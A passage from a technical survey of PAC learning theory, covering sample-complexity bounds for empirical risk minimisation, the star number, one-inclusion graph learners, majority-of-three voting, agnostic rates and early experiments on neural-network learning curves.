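For n below 2/ε the bound exceeds 1 and holds trivially. Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for ε shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every ERM learner has a true error of at most

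(2/n)·(d·log₂(2en/d) + log₂(2/δ)).

Integrating the same inequality over ε bounds the expected error by (2/n)·(d·log₂(2en/d) + 2.5). ERM therefore has a uniform rate of order (d/n)·log(n/d) in the realizable case.

For d = 10 and 95 per cent confidence, the bound is 0.026 at 10,000 examples, 0.0033 at 100,000 and 0.00039 at a million. It guarantees an error of at most 0.1 with 2,144 examples, whereas the 1971 theorem requires about 408,000 to guarantee the same excess risk.

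Blumer and colleagues point out that the faster bound covers only rules that fit the whole sample, whereas the larger sample also gives an accurate estimate of the true error of every other rule. This matters if the labels are noisy or the target lies outside H. For rules that make few training errors, they use a result of Vapnik's on relative deviations. The probability that some rule with true error above ε has a training error at most half its true error is at most 8·Π(2n)·e^(−εn/16). The exponent again contains ε rather than ε², so the guarantee for a rule with very few training errors is almost as strong as for one with none.

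The VC dimension can also give a tighter bound than counting hypotheses when H is finite. There are at least 2^(k(k−1)/2) linear classifiers on k yes/no inputs, so the bound for finite classes requires on the order of k² examples at fixed ε and δ. Their VC dimension is at most k + 1, so the VC bound requires only on the order of k examples.

The theorem can fail without the measurability condition, and Blumer and colleagues give a class of VC dimension 1 on which it does. Assuming the continuum hypothesis, one can well-order the points between 0 and 1 so that only countably many points precede any given point. Let H consist of the empty set and all sets of the form "this point and everything after it", let P be uniform, and let all labels be 0. After any finite sample, some non-empty set in H avoids all the sampled points, and an ERM learner may output it. Its complement is countable, so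 its true error is 1 at every sample size.

### No learner beats d/n

Can a different learner improve on (d/n)·log(n/d)? If H has infinite VC dimension, the earlier argument with coin-flip labels on shattered points shows that every learner's error stays near 1/2, so PAC learning requires a finite VC dimension. Blumer and colleagues apply the same argument to a class of finite VC dimension d, using a uniform distribution on d shattered points, and get an expected error of at least (d − n)/(2d).

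This shows only that a learner needs on the order of d examples, with no dependence on ε. A two-point example, like the earlier one with the curve p(1 − p)^n, adds a requirement of about (1/ε)·ln(1/δ) examples. *A General Lower Bound on the Number of Examples Needed for Learning*, by Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and colleagues, also from 1989, gives a lower bound that scales with the product of d and 1/ε. For d ≥ 2, ε ≤ 1/8 and δ ≤ 1/100, every learner needs at least (d − 1)/(32ε) examples, even if it has unlimited computing power and may output rules outside H.

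Their distribution is again supported on d shattered points. One heavy point has probability 1 − 8ε, and the d − 1 light points share the remaining 8ε equally. The label of the heavy point is known, and fair coin flips determine the others. With ε = 0.01, on average 92 of every 100 examples are the heavy point and give the learner no new information.

Suppose the learner has n = (d − 1)/(32ε) examples. On average, (d − 1)/4 of them are light points. By a Chernoff bound, fewer than (d − 1)/2 of them are light points with probability at least 1 − e^(−1/12), or about 0.08. In that event, at least half of the light points are missing from the sample.

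The learner can only guess the missing labels, so on average it gets at least (d − 1)/4 of them wrong. Each wrong label adds 8ε/(d − 1) to the error, so the average error is at least 2ε. This average is over the coin flips, so at least one fixed labelling has an average error of at least 2ε. If the learner gets the heavy point right, its error never exceeds 8ε, so the average can be 2ε only if the error exceeds ε with probability at least 1/7. The learner therefore fails with probability at least 0.08/7, which is more than 0.01 and so more than δ.

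Changing the probability of each light point to 1/(n + 1), the worst value of p in the two-point example, gives a lower bound on the expected error. Each light point is then missing from the sample with probability more than 1/e, and a missing point adds half its probability to the error on average. Every learner therefore has an expected error of at least (d − 1)/(2e(n + 1)) for some labelling. For d = 10, the two sides compare as follows.

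| Examples | Expected error of every ERM learner is at most | Worst-case expected error of any learner is at least |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.025 | 0.00017 |
| 100,000 | 0.0032 | 0.000017 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00039 | 0.0000017 |

The ratio of the two bounds rises from about 150 to about 230. Most of the ratio comes from loose constants in the proofs, and the logarithm accounts only for its growth.

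For some classes, such as monomials, ERM does not need the log(1/ε) factor. A monomial over k yes/no variables is a conjunction such as "x₁ and not x₃". There are 3^k monomials, because each variable can appear as it is, appear negated, or be absent. By the bound for finite classes, (1/ε)·(k·ln 3 + ln(1/δ)) examples are therefore enough for ERM. Ehrenfeucht and colleagues show that the VC dimension is at least k, so every learner needs at least (k − 1)/(32ε) examples, and ERM is within a constant factor of optimal. On other classes, some ERM learners need the log(1/ε) factor. In 1989 it was still open whether another learner could always avoid it.

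These results cover only the number of examples, whereas Valiant's model also included computing time. Efficient algorithms may need many more examples than the lower bound. For disjunctions of k monomials over m variables, with k fixed, the lower bound is of order m/ε. But Ehrenfeucht and colleagues note that learning these disjunctions with rules of the same form is NP-hard, and the best efficient algorithm they knew used a larger class and on the order of m^k/ε examples.

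### Removing the logarithm when no rule is perfect

In the agnostic case, the 1971 theorem gives ERM a uniform rate of order √(d·log(n/d)/n). The logarithm comes from the union bound, which treats each label pattern as a separate chance of a large gap. But many patterns differ at only a few points, so their gaps are nearly equal. For example, neighbouring threshold rules differ at just one of the n points. A technique called chaining uses this similarity.

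The technique first needs a count of the rules that are really different. Fix n points and suppose that H contains N rules, any two of which disagree on at least a fraction r of them. Pick m = (2·ln N)/r of the points at random. Two given rules agree on all m with probability at most (1 − r)^m, which is at most 1/N². There are fewer than N² pairs, so some choice of m points separates every pair. The N rules then produce N different patterns on m points, and the Sauer-Shelah lemma gives N ≤ (em/d)^d. Solving for N, and ignoring the rounding of m, gives

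N ≤ (2e/r)^(2d).

Importantly, this bound does not depend on n. Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy (2026) note in *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm* that a count of this type by Richard Dudley is enough for chaining. Hanneke and Xu use a sharper count by David Haussler.

After the ghost-sample step, it is enough to control the average of each rule's mistakes when fair coins choose their signs. By the count above, for each k = 0, 1, 2, ... there is a list of at most (2e·4^k)^(2d) rules such that every rule in H agrees with one on the list except on a fraction 4^(−k) of the points. Any rule in H can then be reached by a chain of approximations that starts crude and improves at each step.

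At step k, the chain moves between two rules that differ on a fraction of about 4^(−k) of the points, so the signed average changes by about 2^(−k)/√n. By a union bound, the largest change over all possible moves at that step is of order 2^(−k)·√(k+1)·√(d/n). The factors 2^(−k)·√(k+1) add up to less than 3, however long the chain is, so the largest gap is of order √(d/n), with no logarithm. The logarithm is avoided because the moves between rules that differ on few points, though numerous, hardly change the average.

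Talagrand (1994), in *Sharper Bounds for Gaussian and Empirical Processes*, proved nearly optimal bounds, under natural conditions, on the probability that the largest gap exceeds M/√n. Kontorovich and Pinelis (2016), in *Exact Lower Bounds for the Agnostic Probably-Approximately-Correct (PAC) Machine Learning Model*, state what this line of work implies for ERM, and credit Vapnik and Chervonenkis, Talagrand, Haussler and Philip Long with the main steps. There is a universal constant C such that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the excess risk of every ERM learner is at most

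C·√((d + ln(1/δ))/n).

### No learner beats √(d/n) either

The matching lower bound uses noisy labels instead of missing ones. Let P be uniform on d shattered points. At each point, one label has probability (1 + β)/2 and the other (1 − β)/2, and the learner does not know which label is more likely. Choosing the less likely label at a point adds β/d to the excess risk.

The best the learner can do is to take a majority vote at each point. A point receives about n/d votes, and the margin in favour of the right label has mean βn/d and standard deviation about √(n/d). Write β as z·√(d/n). The vote then goes wrong with about the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds z, and the expected excess risk is about

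√(d/n)·z·Pr(Z > z).

The votes are reliable when z is large, and when z is small they fail often but each mistake adds little to the excess risk. The expected excess risk is greatest at z ≈ 0.75, where the vote fails at about 23 per cent of the points and the expected excess risk is about 0.17·√(d/n). With d = 10, reaching an expected excess risk of 0.01 therefore takes roughly 2,900 examples.

Kontorovich and Pinelis prove that 0.16997… is the exact limiting constant for this problem as n/d grows. They also show that, if n ≥ 12.8d, then for every learner there is a distribution under which its excess risk exceeds √(d/(320n)) with probability at least 0.238. The earlier result had 1/64 in place of 0.238.

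On d shattered points, H contains every labelling, so the majority vote is an ERM learner. ERM therefore attains the best possible constant for this class in the limit, and the differences at finite n come only from tied votes. A larger class with the same VC dimension may have a larger constant. Kontorovich and Pinelis consider the exact value of the largest such constant beyond current methods.

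### What "optimal" means

The best rule in the last construction has an error close to 1/2. Let L* be the lowest true error in H. Mathiasen and colleagues give a lower bound that covers the intermediate cases, based on work by Devroye, Györfi and Lugosi. For a constant level of confidence, the worst-case excess risk of every learner is at least of order

√(L*·d/n) + d/n.

This bound reduces to the realizable one when L* = 0 and to the agnostic one when L* is bounded away from zero. For ERM, the known upper bound has an extra factor of √(log(1/L*)) in the first term and log(n/d) in the second. Hanneke, Larsen and Zhivotovskiy (2024), in *Revisiting Agnostic PAC Learning*, prove that ERM and every other learner that always outputs a member of H must incur the factor √(ln(1/L*)). This factor is modest, about 2.1 at L* = 0.01 and 3.0 at L* = 0.0001. Mathiasen and colleagues construct a learner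 that can output rules outside H and matches the lower bound for every L*, up to a constant. The constant in their theorem is 200 million, so the guarantee is vacuous until the sample size reaches the billions, even for d = 10.

We can now state exactly in what sense ERM is optimal. There are universal constants c, C > 0 such that the following holds for every nontrivial class H of finite VC dimension d ≥ 1 that satisfies the measurability condition, and every n ≥ 2d.

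| | Largest expected error or excess risk of any ERM learner, over all P | Same quantity for any learner whatsoever |
|---|---|---|
| Realizable case (error) | at most C·(d/n)·log(n/d) | at least c·d/n |
| Agnostic case (excess risk) | at most C·√(d/n) | at least c·√(d/n) |

ERM is therefore optimal up to a constant factor in the agnostic case and up to a logarithmic factor in the realizable case. Both results compare worst-case performance over distributions, and the distributions used to prove the lower bounds change with n. In the realizable case the light points have probability of order 1/n, and in the agnostic case the bias of the noisy labels is of order √(d/n). If any one of these distributions is held fixed as n grows, the sample eventually contains every light point and the majority label at each point is eventually correct, so the error or excess risk of ERM falls exponentially.

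## 1994 to the present: the logarithmic factor that ERM cannot always shed

Some ERM learners are as slow as the realizable bound for ERM, (d/n)·log(n/d), so a better proof cannot remove its logarithm. This is true even for the class of singletons, which has VC dimension 1 and in which each rule gives label 1 to exactly one whole number.

### The coupon collector

Let P be the distribution that draws a number uniformly from 1 to m and always labels it 0. P is realizable because the singleton at m + 1 has zero error under it. A program that tries the singletons in order, starting from 1, and returns the first one that fits the sample will output the singleton at the smallest number missing from the sample. As long as any number up to m is missing, the output has a true error of 1/m, which is the largest error any ERM learner can have under P. The program is a natural one and can be written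 without knowing P.

The coupon collector's problem is to find how many draws it takes to see all m numbers. While k numbers are missing, each draw gives one of them with probability k/m, so the average wait for a new number is m/k draws. These waits add up to m·(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m), or roughly m·ln m.

For m = 1,000 the sum is 7,485. The first 500 numbers take 693 draws, while the last one alone takes 1,000. After 5,000 examples about seven numbers are missing on average, and the probability that at least one is missing is 99.9 per cent. The program's expected error is then 0.001, which is five times 1/n.

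To get a rate from this, we let m grow with n. If m is about 2n/ln n, some number is almost certainly missing after n examples, and the error is about ln(n)/(2n). The table shows the program's expected error at each sample size, for the m that makes this error largest. The last column shows a learner that labels everything 0 until it sees a 1, then outputs the matching singleton. This learner is improper because it can output a rule outside H (here, "always 0"). A proper learner always outputs a member of H.

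| Examples | Most harmful m, roughly | Expected error of the ERM program | Largest expected error of the improper learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 230 | 0.0041 | 0.00037 |
| 10,000 | 1,600 | 0.00060 | 0.000037 |
| 100,000 | 12,300 | 0.000079 | 0.0000037 |
| 1,000,000 | 98,000 | 0.0000099 | 0.00000037 |

The program is 11 times worse at 1,000 examples and 27 times worse at a million. Each row needs its own m, since for a fixed m the error falls exponentially once n is well above m·ln m. (Some single distributions also hold ERM to log(n)/n, as Hanneke and Xu showed in 2024.)

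The same idea works for any VC dimension d. The domain is split into d blocks, and each rule gives label 1 to exactly one point in every block. Each block is then a separate coupon-collector problem with about n/d examples, and the errors add up to order (d/n)·log(n/d). The bound of Blumer and colleagues is therefore tight for this class, up to a constant. Hanneke (2015), in *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms*, credits Peter Auer and Ronald Ortner (2007) with showing that ERM cannot avoid the logarithmic factor on some classes.

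### The star number

ERM does not have this problem on other classes, such as thresholds on a line. There, at most two sample points matter, the nearest on either side of the true threshold, so every ERM learner has a rate of 1/n. To tell the two kinds of class apart, we need to know why ERM is slow on the singletons.

The program could err at any one of m points while agreeing with the target at all the others. In general, a star set consists of a set of points and a centre, which is a labelling of those points by some rule in H. For each point, H must also contain a rule whose labelling of the set differs from the centre only at that point. The star number s is the size of the largest star set, or infinite if star sets can be arbitrarily large. Steve Hanneke and Liu Yang introduced the star number in 2015 to study active learning, in which the learner chooses which examples to have labelled.

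Every shattered set is a star set, so s is at least d, but it can be much larger. Half-planes have VC dimension 3 but an infinite star number, because however many points are placed on a circle, a straight line can cut off any one of them from the rest.

A short argument bounds ERM's expected error in terms of the star number s. Suppose we draw n + 1 examples and hold one out. We call its point contested if some rule in H fits the other n examples but mislabels it. If we hold out each example in turn, then for every contested point there is a rule that differs from the target there and at none of the other n points. The contested points therefore form a star set around the target, so there are at most s of them. By symmetry, the last example is contested with probability at most s/(n + 1). ERM trained on the first n examples can mislabel the last one only if it is contested, so its expected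 error is at most s/(n + 1).

If s is much larger than d, Hanneke gets a better bound by analysing the sample in two halves. After the first half, the contested region has probability of order s/n, so on the order of s examples from the second half fall into it. The usual ERM bound, applied to these examples alone, limits the error within the region to order (d/s)·log(s/d). Multiplying by the region's probability gives (d/n)·log(s/d). For n below s, n replaces s in the logarithm, which gives the bound of Blumer and colleagues.

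For the lower bound, he runs the coupon-collector argument on a star set, with the centre as the target. All but one of the points get the same small probability, and the last point gets the rest. Together with the lower bound for all learners, this shows that for some distribution worst-case ERM has an expected error of at least order

(d + log s)/n,

again with n in place of s when n is smaller.

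The two bounds differ in how d and the logarithm combine, and neither can be improved without more information about H. The class with d blocks matches the upper bound. The lower bound is matched by a class whose rules label d special points arbitrarily and, independently, act as a singleton on the whole numbers. The special points contribute an error of order d/n and the singletons add log(n)/n, so d does not multiply the logarithm. *Localization of VC Classes* (2016) notes that ERM attains the optimal order d/n when s is about as large as d.

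If we fix H and let only n grow, the bounds agree. Hanneke and Xu point out that the uniform rate of ERM is then exactly one of three: 1/n if s is finite, log(n)/n if s is infinite but d is finite, and no convergence if d is infinite.

| Class | VC dimension | Star number | Uniform rate of ERM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds on a line | 1 | 2 | 1/n |
| Singletons on the whole numbers | 1 | infinite | log(n)/n |
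| Half-planes | 3 | infinite | log(n)/n |
| All subsets of the whole numbers | infinite | infinite | none |

Most classes of practical interest have an infinite star number, so ERM's worst-case error usually includes the logarithmic factor. However, the factor appears only under unfavourable distributions. For example, Hanneke recovers a 2013 result of Maria-Florina Balcan and Philip Long on linear classifiers whose boundary passes through the origin. Under a family of distributions that includes the standard normal, every ERM learner for this class has an error of order k/n, without the logarithmic factor, where k is the number of input variables.

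### Breaking ties well

These rates describe worst-case ERM, and a careful choice among the rules that fit the sample can do better. For example, a learner can output the smallest rectangle around the positive examples. The same approach works for any class H that is closed under intersection, meaning that the overlap of the regions labelled 1 by any collection of rules in H is itself the region labelled 1 by some rule in H. The learner outputs the smallest region that fits, and further examples can only shrink the part of the domain on which it errs. Hanneke shows that its expected error is at most (21d + 34)/n, with no logarithm. Malte Darnstädt had independently obtained the same order in 2015.

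Linear classifiers are not closed under intersection, but the support vector machine (SVM) avoids the logarithmic factor in expected error for them. When a linear classifier fits the sample, the SVM outputs the one with the widest margin between the two labels. With k inputs, at most k + 1 examples determine the output, so removing any other example leaves it unchanged. If we again hold out one of n + 1 examples, the SVM can misclassify it only if it is one of those k + 1, so the expected error is at most (k + 1)/(n + 1). Vapnik and Chervonenkis knew this by 1966 but asked whether an equally good bound holds with high probability.

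Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020), in *Proper Learning, Helly Number, and an Optimal SVM Bound*, proved that it does. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error of the SVM is below

(2/(n − 2k − 2))·((k + 1)·ln 4 + ln(1/δ)).

For nine inputs, 10,000 examples and 95 per cent confidence, this bound is 0.0034, while the general ERM bound for the same class is 0.026. The constants in the smaller bound are low enough for the result to matter at ordinary sample sizes.

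For some other classes, no tie-breaking rule helps. Let the domain have 1,001 points and let H consist of all the singletons. P draws uniformly from 1,000 of the points, always with label 0, and never draws the remaining one. The singleton at that point has zero error, and the others each have error 0.001. A proper learner must output a singleton, and it can only guess among the points missing from the sample. After 5,000 examples the guess is wrong about 85 per cent of the time, averaged over which point P leaves out. An improper learner could output "always 0", which has zero error.

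In their paper on proper learning, Bousquet and colleagues call such a set a hollow star, because H contains every rule around the centre but not the centre. For every d, they construct a class with arbitrarily large hollow stars on which every proper learner needs on the order of (1/ε)·(d·log(1/ε) + log(1/δ)) examples. For linear classifiers with k inputs, the largest hollow star has k + 2 points, which does not rule out a proper learner as good as the SVM.

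### The one-inclusion graph

A learner with an expected error of order d/n for every VC class must therefore be improper. David Haussler, Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth published the first one in 1994. Their learner chooses no rule in advance. To label a new point x, it builds the one-inclusion graph. The vertices are the label patterns that H produces on the n training points and x together, and an edge joins two patterns if they differ at exactly one point.

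The training labels leave one or two possible patterns. If there is only one, it determines the label of x. If there are two, they differ only at x, so an edge joins them. The learner assigns a direction to every edge in advance, without looking at the labels, and predicts the label x has in the pattern that the edge points to.

Suppose we hold out each of the n + 1 points in turn. The true labels form one vertex of the graph, and the learner errs exactly when the edge for the held-out point is directed away from this vertex. Its total number of mistakes is the number of edges leaving the vertex, so we should direct the edges to keep that number small at every vertex.

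With VC dimension d, it is possible to have at most d outgoing edges everywhere. The column-by-column process that proved the Sauer-Shelah lemma never reduces the number of edges. In the final table every row has at most d ones, and each edge turns a single 1 into a 0, so there are at most d edges per row. The same bound holds for every subset of the patterns, and by a version of Hall's theorem we can then direct the edges so that no vertex has more than d outgoing ones. The learner makes at most d mistakes on the n + 1 held-out points, and by symmetry its expected error is at most

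d/(n + 1).

For d = 10 and 10,000 examples this is 0.0010, compared with an upper bound of 0.025 for ERM.

For the singletons, the graph on n + 1 distinct points has the "all 0" pattern at its centre, joined by an edge to each of the n + 1 patterns with a single 1. Directing every edge inwards gives the improper learner from the coupon-collector table. If all edges point outwards, the learner gives label 1 to every unseen point, and under a target of "always 0" all n + 1 held-out predictions are wrong. *The Star Number and Eluder Dimension* (Hanneke, 2024) describes the star number as the largest possible number of edges at a vertex of the graph. The bound s/(n + 1) for ERM counts all of these edges, while only the outgoing ones count towards the one-inclusion learner's error.

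The guarantee holds on average over samples. Warmuth conjectured in 2004 that the learner is also optimal with high probability, but *Majority-of-Three* (Aden-Ali, Høgsgaard and colleagues, 2024) reports that this turned out to be false. On some classes, a valid choice of directions gives an error of order d/(δn) with probability at least δ. The worst one per cent of samples can thus produce an error a hundred times larger than d/n. A majority vote over one-inclusion learners trained on the first n/2, n/2 + 1, …, n examples fixes this. The learner still needs a new graph for every point it labels, and the number of patterns grows like n^d.

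### Votes among ERM outputs

The other way to avoid the logarithm is to run ERM several times on different parts of the sample and take a majority vote. Hans Simon (2015) used three runs, training on the first third of the sample, the first two thirds, and the whole sample. This reduced the factor log(n/d) to log log(n/d).

Hanneke removed the factor entirely in 2016 with a recursive scheme. It splits the data into quarters and calls itself three times on one quarter, each time adding a different pair of the other quarters to the training set. For about a million examples, the scheme calls ERM 3^10 = 59,049 times. In 2023 Kasper Green Larsen proved that bagging, which practitioners have used since the 1990s, is also optimal. Bagging trains each voter on examples drawn at random with replacement from the sample, and on the order of log(n/δ) voters are enough. *Efficient Optimal PAC Learning*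 (Høgsgaard, 2025) gives another optimal learner, with a different trade-off in how much computation the ERM calls need.

Aden-Ali and colleagues studied the simplest candidate, a majority vote of the same ERM learner trained on three disjoint thirds of the sample. The vote errs at a point only if at least two of the three outputs err there. In the example with 1,000 numbers and 5,000 examples, each run picks a number missing from its own third, and the runs seldom pick the same one. The expected error falls from 0.0010 for a single run on all the data to about 0.00028 for the vote.

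Their proof makes this precise for every class. Let p(x) be the probability that ERM errs at x after training on n/3 examples. Two runs on disjoint thirds are independent, so they both err at x with probability p(x)². The proof groups the points by difficulty, with p(x) between 2^(−i) and 2^(−i+1) in group i. On average, ERM errs on at least a fraction 2^(−i) of this group. The ordinary ERM bound also applies to the training examples that fall into the group, and it allows such a high error only if the group's total probability is at most of order i·2^i·d/n. Since p(x)² is at most 4·4^(−i), the group adds at most order i·2^(−i)·d/n to the probability that both runs err. The sum over all i is a constant times d/n.

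The expected error of the vote is thus of order d/n, whichever ERM learner it uses. For a guarantee with probability 1 − δ, Aden-Ali and colleagues had an extra factor of log log(min(n/d, 1/δ)) on the term d/n and conjectured that it was unnecessary. Rawal and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *Majority-of-Three is Optimal*, proved the conjecture. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error of the vote is at most

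10^7·(d + ln(1/δ))/n.

To turn a bound that holds on average into one that holds with high probability, they bound all moments of the probability that two runs err together. Running GPT-5.5 Pro on an outline of their earlier, longer proof led to the paper's short recursive argument. For d = 10 and 95 per cent confidence, the bound is vacuous below about 130 million examples, so it settles the rate but is not useful for planning.

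The table compares the voting learners with a single run of ERM. The counts for Hanneke's vote come from *Learning with Monotone Adversarial Corruptions* (2026), which treats the optimal voting learners as a single family.

| Learner | Runs of ERM | Examples per run | Error with probability 1 − δ, up to a constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single ERM, worst case | 1 | n | (d·log(n/d) + log(1/δ))/n |
| Simon, 2015 | 3 | n/3, 2n/3 and n | (d·log log(n/d) + log(1/δ))/n |
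| Hanneke, 2016 | about n^0.79 | at least n/2 | (d + log(1/δ))/n |
| Bagging | order log(n/δ) | a constant fraction of n | (d + log(1/δ))/n |
| Majority of three | 3 | n/3 | (d + log(1/δ))/n |

Simon's voters are trained on more data than those in the majority of three, but his vote has a worse guarantee. A better proof could not close the gap, because Aden-Ali and colleagues construct a class and an ERM learner for which his vote has an error of order (d/n)·log log(n/d) with probability at least 2/3. His three samples share their first third, so the voters tend to make the same mistakes.

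### When the best rule has a small error

In the agnostic case, ERM and all other proper learners are suboptimal by a factor of √(ln(1/L*)) when the bound depends on L*, the lowest true error in H. Hanneke and colleagues prove this with a class that resembles the hollow star. The correct label is always 1, and each rule in H mislabels exactly d of u points as 0. The best rule errs on the d points with the least probability, so a proper learner has to find these points.

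Let d = 10 and u = 1,000, with ten secret points of probability 0.0008 each and the others slightly above 0.001. The best rule picks the secret points, and its error is their total probability, 0.008. After 100,000 examples, an ordinary point has appeared about 100 times, with a standard deviation of about 10, and a secret point about 80 times. ERM picks the ten points that have appeared least often. Several of the 990 ordinary points will have appeared fewer than 77 times by chance, and about two thirds of ERM's picks are ordinary, which makes its excess risk about 0.0013. In general, the d least frequent of u equally likely points fall about √(2·ln(u/d)) standard deviations below the average count. The extra factor comes from this logarithm, since u/d is about 1/L*.

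An improper learner can avoid the logarithmic factor. The one that Hanneke and colleagues propose looks for two rules in H that both have nearly the lowest error but disagree on a sizeable part of the domain. If there is no such pair, all the good rules are nearly alike, and a sharper analysis shows that ERM itself avoids the factor. If there is a pair, exactly one of the two rules errs at each point where they disagree. A good part of their mistakes therefore occurs there, so both have a lower error on the rest of the domain.

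The learner repeats the search on the region where the pair agrees, until the best error there is lower than L* by a factor of about ln(1/L*) and ERM's extra factor no longer matters. The points on which some pair disagreed have a total probability of order L*, so a separate run of ERM on them is accurate enough. The method reaches the optimal order √(L*·d/n) except when L* is very small, where a factor of ln^5(n/d) remains on the term d/n.

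Mathiasen and colleagues removed that last factor in August 2026 by returning to the one-inclusion graph. With noisy labels, there may be no rule in H that produces the true pattern, so they direct the edges between all possible patterns. For each edge, they consider hiding a random half of the points, including the one to predict, and fitting ERM to the rest. They weight the edge's two directions using the label that ERM gives to the point to predict, averaged over the random halves. If the best rule in H makes r mistakes on n points, the resulting learner makes at most r + 120·√(d·r) + 7,202·d mistakes when each point is held out in turn. The coefficient of r is exactly 1, which is necessary for an excess-risk bound. Averaging over growing parts of the sample then gives the high-probability guarantee, and the final step is ERM again, on a class of thresholds.

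Under one kind of noise, even improper learners cannot always avoid the logarithm. Suppose the best possible rule belongs to H and noise flips each label with a probability of at most some fixed number below 1/2. Hanneke shows that the best uniform rate any learner can achieve for the excess risk is 1/n if the star number is finite and log(n)/n if it is infinite. The singletons again show why. Suppose only one of 1,000 numbers has the correct label 1, and noise flips each label with probability 1/10. If each number appears three times, on average one of the other 999 has the label 1 all three times by chance. A learner cannot reliably tell that number from the right one. Always predicting 0 does not solve the problem, because it mislabels the number whose correct label is 1.

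## 1990 to 2021: learning curves faster than the worst case

The uniform rates describe the worst distribution at each sample size, but the learning curve for a fixed distribution can fall much faster. Experiments with small neural networks suggested this before there was a general theory. In *Can neural networks do better than the Vapnik-Chervonenkis bounds?* (1990), Cohn and Tesauro trained networks on four simple tasks and measured how average error depended on the number of examples.

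### Yes/no inputs and real inputs

Two of the tasks differ only in their inputs. In "majority", the input is a list of 50 zeros and ones, and the label is 1 if more than 25 of them are ones. In "real-valued threshold", the input is a list of 50 numbers between 0 and 1, and the label is 1 if their sum exceeds 25. A network without hidden units, which is a linear classifier with a smoothed output, can solve both.

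Cohn and Tesauro drew the inputs uniformly and trained each network by back-propagation until it classified every training example correctly. Each finished network therefore minimised empirical risk, and back-propagation determined which of the possible minimisers was chosen. They trained 20 networks at each of 24 sample sizes from 40 to 500 and tested them on 2,048 new examples. They discarded the runs that failed to converge, which were 3.8 per cent for majority and 7.7 per cent for the real-valued task.

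If the error falls exponentially with the sample size n, plotting its logarithm against n gives a straight line, and if it falls like 1/n, plotting its reciprocal does. For majority, the exponential line had a squared correlation of 0.982 with the data. To test the fit, Cohn and Tesauro generated artificial data by adding noise of the measured size to each fitted curve. The real data fitted the exponential law better than 40 per cent of the artificial data sets did, but fitted the 1/n law better than only 6 per cent. For the real-valued task, the 1/n law fitted better, with a squared correlation of 0.996 compared with 0.943 for the exponential law.

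The other two tasks added a yes/no input that reverses the label when it is 1. The networks had 26 inputs and three hidden units, with 40 runs at each of 49 sample sizes up to 1,000. From 200 examples on, the version with real inputs again followed 1/n (0.997, against 0.959 for the exponential law). The version with yes/no inputs looked exponential (0.994, against 0.940 for 1/n), though the comparison with artificial data was inconclusive. All four curves lay below the VC bounds, and the two for real inputs were within roughly a constant factor of them.

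The sample sizes in these fits span only a factor of 12 for the simpler tasks and 5 for the harder ones, so the measurements can't establish how the curves behave in the long run. But they show a clear difference between tasks with nearly the same VC bounds.

Some statistical theories of the time predicted exponential curves if there was a "gap" near perfect performance, meaning that no rule has an error between zero and some fixed level g. All imperfect rules would then soon drop out of the version space. In a longer study, Cohn and Tesauro (1992), in *How Tight Are the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Bounds?*, found no evidence of such a gap. For majority there is practically none. A slight adjustment of the weights gives a linear classifier that disagrees with majority on just one of the 2^50 inputs, so its error is about 10^(−15). In the 1990 paper, Cohn and Tesauro had suggested that training might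 somehow avoid these nearly perfect rules. The curves were still a test case for theorists a decade later, for example for Gu and Takahashi (2000), in *Exponential or Polynomial Learning Curves?*

### Chains of rules

Schuurmans looked for the dividing line in the class H. If H is finite, every ERM learner has an exponential universal rate. For a given P, let ε be the smallest positive error of any rule in H. By the union bound, the probability that some rule with positive error fits all n examples is at most |H|·(1 − ε)^n, where |H| is the number of rules.

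This argument covers majority, because there are only finitely many distinct linear classifiers on 50 yes/no inputs. But it doesn't explain the measured curve. With ε = 2^(−50) and at least 2^1225 rules, the bound falls below 1 only after about 10^18 examples. The exponential decay at a few hundred examples must come from the uniform distribution and the training algorithm, which the argument doesn't use.

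For infinite classes, Schuurmans studied chains, in which, for any two rules, the region that one labels 1 contains the region that the other labels 1. Thresholds are the standard example. A chain has VC dimension at most 1, so its optimal rate is never slower than 1/n, and the only question is whether it is faster.

Thresholds on the whole numbers can be learned at an exponential rate. One learner that achieves this places its threshold at the smallest number labelled 1 in the sample, or outputs "always 0" if there is none. If the label 1 has positive probability under P, there is a smallest number that occurs with that label, and it has some probability p > 0. Once this number is in the sample, the learner's error is zero, so its expected error after n examples is at most (1 − p)^n.

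On the real line this argument fails, because there may be no smallest point with label 1. However close the sample comes to the true threshold, P can still put probability on points in between.

Schuurmans showed that the rate for any chain depends on whether it is somewhere dense, meaning that it contains an infinite set of rules in which there is always a third rule between any two. If a chain is not somewhere dense, some learner has an exponential rate. If it is, no learner is faster than n^(−(1+ε)) for any ε > 0, and under further conditions he could strengthen this bound to exactly 1/n. Classes of the same size can therefore have different rates. Thresholds at whole numbers and thresholds at rational numbers both form countable classes, but the rational thresholds are dense and so have the slow rate.

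### Classes where fixing the distribution does not help

The 1/n lower bounds of the 1980s allow the distribution to change with n. Antos and Lugosi (1998), in *Strong Minimax Lower Bounds for Learning*, asked when a single distribution can keep the error that high. Their basic class has k copies of the interval from 0 to 1, each with its own threshold: points up to the threshold have label 1, and points beyond it have label 0. The VC dimension is k. They prove that, for every learner and with P uniform over the k intervals, there is one fixed choice of thresholds for which the expected error exceeds

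(1 − ε)·k/(2n)

for infinitely many n, however small ε > 0 is. The one-inclusion learner of 1994 has an expected error of at most k/(n + 1) on this class, so fixing the distribution and the thresholds gains at most a factor of about 2.

The value k/(2n) comes from choosing the thresholds at random and considering a new point u, whose nearest sample points on either side in the same interval are l and r. If the threshold lies between l and u, the label of u is 0. If it lies between u and r, the label is 1. The sample is the same in both cases, so the learner errs in one of them, and the probability of an error is at least the smaller of the two distances u − l and r − u. Each interval has about n/k sample points, so each distance is about k/n on average, and the smaller of the two is about k/(2n).

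This bounds the error averaged over the thresholds, separately for each n. It does not give one choice of thresholds that is bad for infinitely many n, because different choices could be bad at different n. Antos and Lugosi show that this can happen, using the singletons on the whole numbers. If i has probability roughly proportional to 1/(i·log²i) under P, and the target singleton has the same distribution, every learner has an average error of at least order n^(−5/2). Yet there is a learner whose error falls exponentially for each target. The average stays high because at each n a few rare targets remain unseen.

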